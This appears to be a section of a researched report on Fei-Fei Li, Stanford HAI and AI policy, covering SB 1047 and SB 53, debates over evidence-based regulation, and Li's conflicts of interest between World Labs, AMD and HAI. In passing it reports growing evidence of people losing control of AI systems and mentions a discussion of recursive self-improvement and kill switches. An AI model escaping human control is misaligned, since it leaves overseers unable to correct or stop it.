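The best evidence against the charge is Li's later work on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's group published in June 2025. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who had sat on HAI's advisory council. Rishi Bommasani of CRFM was one of the report's lead writers.

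They argued that lawmakers should also consider harms that had not yet happened, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. They also reported that evidence of AI helping novices with weapons, and of people losing control of AI systems, had grown since their draft in March. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess models, that the law protect whistleblowers and that companies report dangerous incidents.

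Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill targets catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It creates a system for reporting critical incidents and requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it sets no particular standard for them to meet. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required developers to take reasonable care and have their compliance audited.

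Within a year of opposing one law on catastrophic risk, Li had helped to shape another. This suggests that she disagreed about how to regulate such risks, preferring disclosure to legal liability, rather than wanting the state to ignore them. However, the report was a joint work for a governor and may not reflect her own priorities. If the account of her 2026 interview is accurate, she still thought that talk of extinction did more harm than good.

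Other work at HAI also counts against the charge. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, several of them from Stanford, proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines and other existing tools. They found that the available studies were too limited to establish this risk for many kinds of misuse. They took weapons and cyberattacks seriously but asked for evidence about them. SB 1047 used a similar test by excluding harms from information that was already public.

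In September 2026, Stanford HAI published "Can AI Be Slowed Down?", a discussion between Rob Reich and his Stanford colleagues Surya Ganguli and Diyi Yang. They considered recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and whether a kill switch could make advanced AI safer. HAI clearly discusses these subjects. The share of its research money that goes to them would be a better measure of its priorities than its leaders' remarks, but nobody seems to have calculated it.

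### When should policy wait for evidence?

The argument about HAI stems from a disagreement about what lawmakers should do when a harm would be terrible but its probability is unknown. An analysis for the California State Assembly quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead.

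Ng favors waiting. He argues that SB 1047 would have raised costs without improving safety, because it regulated a general technology instead of particular uses. He also thinks that vague, speculative dangers make it easier for lobbyists to win rules that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. He quotes Newsom's complaint that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. On this view, "science, not science fiction" means that lawmakers should show that a rule addresses a demonstrable risk before they impose it.

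A precaution can be worthwhile long before anyone can demonstrate the risk. Suppose that a set of safety tests costs $10 million and might prevent $500 million of damage, SB 1047's threshold for critical harm from a cyberattack without mass casualties. The tests pay for themselves if they reduce the chance of that damage by more than 2 percentage points (10 divided by 500). Nobody could measure such a small change in the probability of something that has never happened, so a lawmaker who insists on proof is in effect treating the reduction as zero. But the same arithmetic could justify almost any precaution if the imagined harm is large enough, so Ng's worry about speculation has some merit.

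Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raise a different objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They propose that the first rules make companies produce and share the evidence. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. That history doesn't show that Li or HAI has done the same.

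Their argument weakens Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, because the bill's testing, auditing and incident reports would have produced some of the evidence he found lacking. The argument is much more consistent with the California report, in which Li and her co-authors recommended disclosure and incident reporting for much the same reason. The quality of the evidence is another problem. In September 2026, HAI publicised Stanford research that found the standard tests used to rank AI models, including on safety, often don't measure what they are supposed to. Lawmakers who wait for such tests to reveal a danger may act too late or respond to a false alarm.

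Some critics think catastrophic risk already gets too much attention, and for them HAI's emphasis is right. Ng cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that people have taken over the term "AI safety" to describe speculative risks with little scientific basis. Timnit Gebru has also attacked the industry's talk of existential risk. In an interview with Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she called the companies' approach to regulation a "ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to control the rules that govern them.

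But Gebru and Ng want very different policies. Ng wants lawmakers to regulate how AI models are used, not the models themselves. Gebru wants them to hold AI companies liable under existing laws, which is much closer to what Wiener was trying to do than to what Li was defending.

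## Did Fei-Fei Li's company conflict with her role at HAI?

Fei-Fei Li co-founded World Labs in early 2024 and remained a co-director of HAI for about two more years. Holding both roles was a conflict of interest because HAI's work on AI policy and research could affect her company. No source reports that she broke a Stanford rule or used HAI to help her company. Her critics make the narrower complaint that she argued in print against an AI safety bill without telling readers about the company or its investors.

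### Two jobs at once

World Labs builds world models, AI systems that represent an environment and predict how it changes in response to action. Li started the company with colleagues including Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall, according to Dina (2026) in *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was an early investor. In its account of the investment, the firm wrote that Li had advised it on AI "many times" before she brought it the idea.

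Reuters' *Exclusive-Stanford AI leader Fei-Fei Li building 'spatial intelligence' startup* (2024) broke the news of the company in early May 2024 and named Andreessen Horowitz as an investor. Li did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. In July, SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024) relayed a Financial Times report that the company, World Labs, had raised about $100 million and was worth more than $1 billion.

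World Labs announced its funding on 13 September. According to Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024), the $230 million came from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures, a Canadian firm where Li was a scientific partner. The venture arms of the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Nvidia also invested.

Li's Stanford profile listed her as on partial leave from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. The leave applied to her professorship, and she kept her post at the institute. Fortune's profile from this period, *Fei-Fei Li*, describes her as on temporary leave from the computer science department while continuing to oversee HAI. Stanford HAI's archived leadership page from February 2025 marked her professorship "On Leave" but not her co-directorship. It also listed Landay as acting co-director, so he may have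 taken over some of her work, but how Li divided her time is unclear.

In February 2026 World Labs raised another $1 billion from investors including AMD and Nvidia. By then Landay seems to have been HAI's sole director. In May Li became co-chair of HAI's advisory council and special advisor to Stanford's president. Stanford said the advisor role covers research, partnerships, education and student careers across all seven schools. She was still on partial leave in July, more than six months after the end date listed in her earlier profile.

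AMD agreed on 28 September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*, 2026). It had already invested in the company twice (AMD, *Investing in World Labs*). The sale closed on 16 November (EconoTimes, *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team*, 2026), when Li became AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president, reporting to its chief executive, Lisa Su. World Labs' shareholders received about 14.98 million AMD shares (财联社, *李飞飞正式加入AMD*, 2026), but Li's portion is unknown.

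It is also unclear which Stanford posts she has kept. A mid-2026 copy of her HAI profile, *Fei-Fei Li*, lists her as founding director, professor, senior fellow and member of the advisory council. The day after AMD announced the deal, Kitson (2026) still called her a Stanford professor in *AMD buys firm founded by AI 'godmother' Fei-Fei Li*. HAI's list of its people in November included her as founding director. No available statement from Stanford or AMD confirms whether she remains on leave, co-chairs the council or advises the president now that the sale has closed.

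### What Fortune's readers were not told

Fortune published Li's op-ed against SB 1047 on 6 August 2024. It described her as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI" in its note about her, but did not mention World Labs. Andreessen Horowitz was campaigning hard against the same bill. a16z (2024) had written to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, four days before the op-ed appeared, arguing that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles".

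The journalists Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely criticised the omission before Newsom vetoed the bill. In *Lies and deception* (2024), they accused Andreessen Horowitz of spreading false claims that more reputable people then repeated. They gave Li's warning about the "kill switch" as an example and added that she had "failed to disclose" the firm's investment in her company. Lovely went further in The Guardian on 16 October, writing that Li had "parroted" the firm's "misleading talking points".

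The omission is documented, but the claim that Li parroted the firm is an inference. Li and the firm made similar arguments, and both called the bill arbitrary. But Fortune (2024) had listed Li among the bill's opponents by 15 July, more than two weeks before the firm's letter. The firm was already campaigning by then too, so the dates don't show who influenced whom. Li had advised the firm for years, and she may have shaped its views, adopted them or simply agreed with it. Neither Hashim nor Lovely reported any contact between Li and the firm about the op-ed.

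Disclosure means telling readers about a stake where they meet the argument. In Li's defence, the press had already reported both the company and its main investor, so anyone who followed AI news could have known. But someone reading Fortune that morning had no reason to look up an article from May. World Labs had not yet announced itself, which may explain the silence. After it did, Fortune (2024) mentioned the company and its $230 million in a report on the veto, and again identified Li as its founder that December.

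We don't know what Li told Fortune's editors or who wrote the note about her. The magazine may therefore be partly responsible, although Li could have mentioned the company in the op-ed itself.

Another defence is that people with no known stake in World Labs also opposed the bill. The best-known, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, are poor evidence because they had industry ties of their own. But Hashim and Lovely themselves credited two other critics, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, with objecting in good faith. So a person could reach Li's conclusion without owning part of an AI company, though this doesn't show whether Li would have.

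The bill might not have applied to World Labs, because of the $100 million threshold for training costs. When Li wrote the op-ed, her company had reportedly raised about that much in total, so it could not have afforded to train a model above the threshold. Even after the September announcement, one $100 million training run would have used 43 percent of its funding. World Labs could more easily have crossed the bill's $10 million threshold for retraining someone else's large model, but it is unknown whether it planned to. By 2026 it could have afforded to cross either threshold.

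This weakens the suggestion that Li was protecting her company from regulation, but she still had a conflict of interest. World Labs depended on Andreessen Horowitz for money, and the firm wanted the bill to fail, so Li had a reason to avoid annoying an investor even if the law would never have affected her models. There is no evidence that this changed what she wrote. But a sentence about World Labs would have told readers that she ran a start-up, and they might then have weighed her defence of "little tech" differently.

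### The 2026 brief on world models

HAI disclosed far more when Li wrote about her company's own technology. In July 2026, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways for governments to regulate and support world models. Li was one of nine authors. A footnote at the brief's first mention of World Labs identifies her as its chief executive, on partial leave from Stanford. A disclaimer at the end repeats this and adds that HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, which also build world models.

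The disclosure is incomplete. Nvidia had invested in World Labs as well as funding HAI, but the disclaimer mentions only the HAI money. The biographical notes on the last page list only Li's Stanford titles.

The brief also relies on a classification of world models by function, which Li had published on the World Labs Substack on 3 June. Renderers generate images or video of a world, simulators model how that world behaves, and planners decide what a machine should do in it. The main text credits the scheme to "Stanford Professor Fei-Fei Li", and a note under a table mentions the World Labs connection.

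The classification matters because Zhang and colleagues want the strictness of testing to depend on what a system does. They would judge a renderer for concept art by how convincing its output looks, but require a simulator for infrastructure planning to get the physics right. They name World Labs' product Marble, which generates 3D scenes, as an example of a renderer. A company executive therefore supplied the categories for deciding how much scrutiny products like hers should face. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that developers could easily game rules based on these categories, and recommend tying safeguards to the setting where a system is used.

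Nobody seems to have published a criticism of the brief on these grounds. The table compares the brief's main recommendations with World Labs' likely interests at the time. It is an analysis of incentives, not evidence of anyone's motives.

| Recommendation | How it could help World Labs | How it could hurt World Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding for shared robot data and simulation environments | It would gain data that start-ups struggle to collect | Rivals would get the same data, and free simulators could compete with its products |
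| Safeguards that depend on how people use a system | Design and entertainment tools would face light rules | Its work on robots would face stricter ones |
| Independent evaluation, including control over the test conditions | A good result could win over buyers who prefer larger firms | It would lose control over how buyers judge its models |
| Government purchasing that supports testing | Governments could become customers | It might have to open its simulators to inspection |
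| Deletion of unneeded raw sensor data | Developers might use more simulation instead | It would have less data for future models |

The brief's proposals carried real costs for World Labs, especially as it was moving into robotics. That month it bought SceniX, a company that works on simulation for robots (Li, Li and Casado, 2026, *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*). Under the proposals, the closer its products came to controlling machines, the more testing they would need. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that no existing benchmark was good enough to approve a world model for safety-critical use, an awkward finding for any company hoping to sell one.

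Most of the recommendations can be explained without Li's stake. HAI had long supported public computing for researchers, and its staff had argued for independent evaluation of other AI systems. Both policies would be natural choices for the brief's other authors, who all listed posts at Stanford.

Her influence is harder to rule out in the brief's description of the technology. The brief calls early American leadership in world models "an urgent national security priority" and a rigid set of rules "premature and ill-conceived". Both views suit a company that builds world models, though many people without such a company also hold them. The brief notes that when Google DeepMind released Genie 3 in 2025, its scenes stayed coherent for only a few minutes. It presents Marble as an example of the most commercially mature category and reports no specific test of Marble's limits. However, the brief's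 general warning that renderers can look right and still be wrong also applies to Marble.

HAI was much less open when it publicized the brief. Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), an interview with Li, Russell Wald and Amy Zegart published on 4 August, introduced Li only as HAI's founding director. In it, she named Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Tencent among the companies developing world models, then mentioned "startups" without naming her own.

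Li said in the interview that she was concerned about concentration, because the need to gather data with physical machines favoured "a small number of well-capitalized firms". Her company, World Labs, had raised $1 billion six months earlier. It was still much smaller than Google or Nvidia, and her concern may well be justified, but readers needed to know that she ran one of their competitors. HAI's own brief already contained the disclosure, so leaving it out of the interview looks more like carelessness than concealment. HAI could fix this by adding the footnote to the interview page.

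### What Stanford's rules cover

Stanford has long allowed full-time professors to spend up to 13 days a quarter on consulting, but its faculty policy bars those on full-time active duty from significant management jobs elsewhere. Professors must also report outside interests to the university. Running World Labs while working full time at Stanford would have conflicted with the policy, which probably explains why Li took leave.

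It is less clear how these rules apply to someone on partial leave who still helps lead an institute. Leave frees up time but doesn't remove the financial stake. A co-director can also influence hiring, grants and policy work that affect her company's field. The usual safeguard would be for her to stay out of those decisions. Stanford may have required this of Li, but no available source describes such an arrangement.

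Li could have followed every internal procedure for reporting her interest to the university and still left the public, including Fortune's readers, uninformed. HAI's fundraising policy doesn't address this problem either, because it deals with conditions that donors might impose, and Li was one of the institute's leaders.

### How unusual was the arrangement?

Many computer scientists combine university and industry work. Fei-Fei Li had done so before, as a vice president at Google from January 2017 to September 2018 while on sabbatical. SceniX's co-founder Yunzhu Li is an assistant professor at Columbia University. Percy Liang, who directs CRFM at HAI, co-founded Together AI, which sells computing for open AI models. Yejin Choi, who holds a professorship named after HAI, has also worked for Nvidia. The arrangement is familiar at Stanford, but these examples don't show how often it causes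 trouble.

Abdalla and Abdalla found that industry ties are widespread among Stanford's computer scientists, but an old internship or grant is a much weaker interest than owning part of a company and running it. Li's position was also more sensitive than most because she co-directed an institute that advises lawmakers.

The case for allowing such roles is that some research has become too expensive for universities. Li had long complained that companies could spend far more on AI than academics or government laboratories. The $1 billion that World Labs raised in February 2026 was about 28 times HAI's entire income for 2024–25. World models also need records of machines acting in the physical world, which may be easier for a company to collect. If Stanford made its professors choose between the university and their companies, it might lose some of its best researchers, and its students and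 policy staff would lose access to people who know how companies build these systems.

This is a good argument for letting Li do both jobs, but it depends on readers and colleagues knowing when she has a stake. That matters more now that she has moved to AMD. Nvidia, AMD's main rival, has funded HAI, and HAI now runs Stanford's Marlowe computing cluster. If Li still co-chairs the council and advises the president, an AMD executive is helping HAI raise money from the technology industry and advising Stanford on its AI partnerships. Stanford could keep her out of decisions about buying chips or accepting gifts from AMD and its competitors, and publish the terms.
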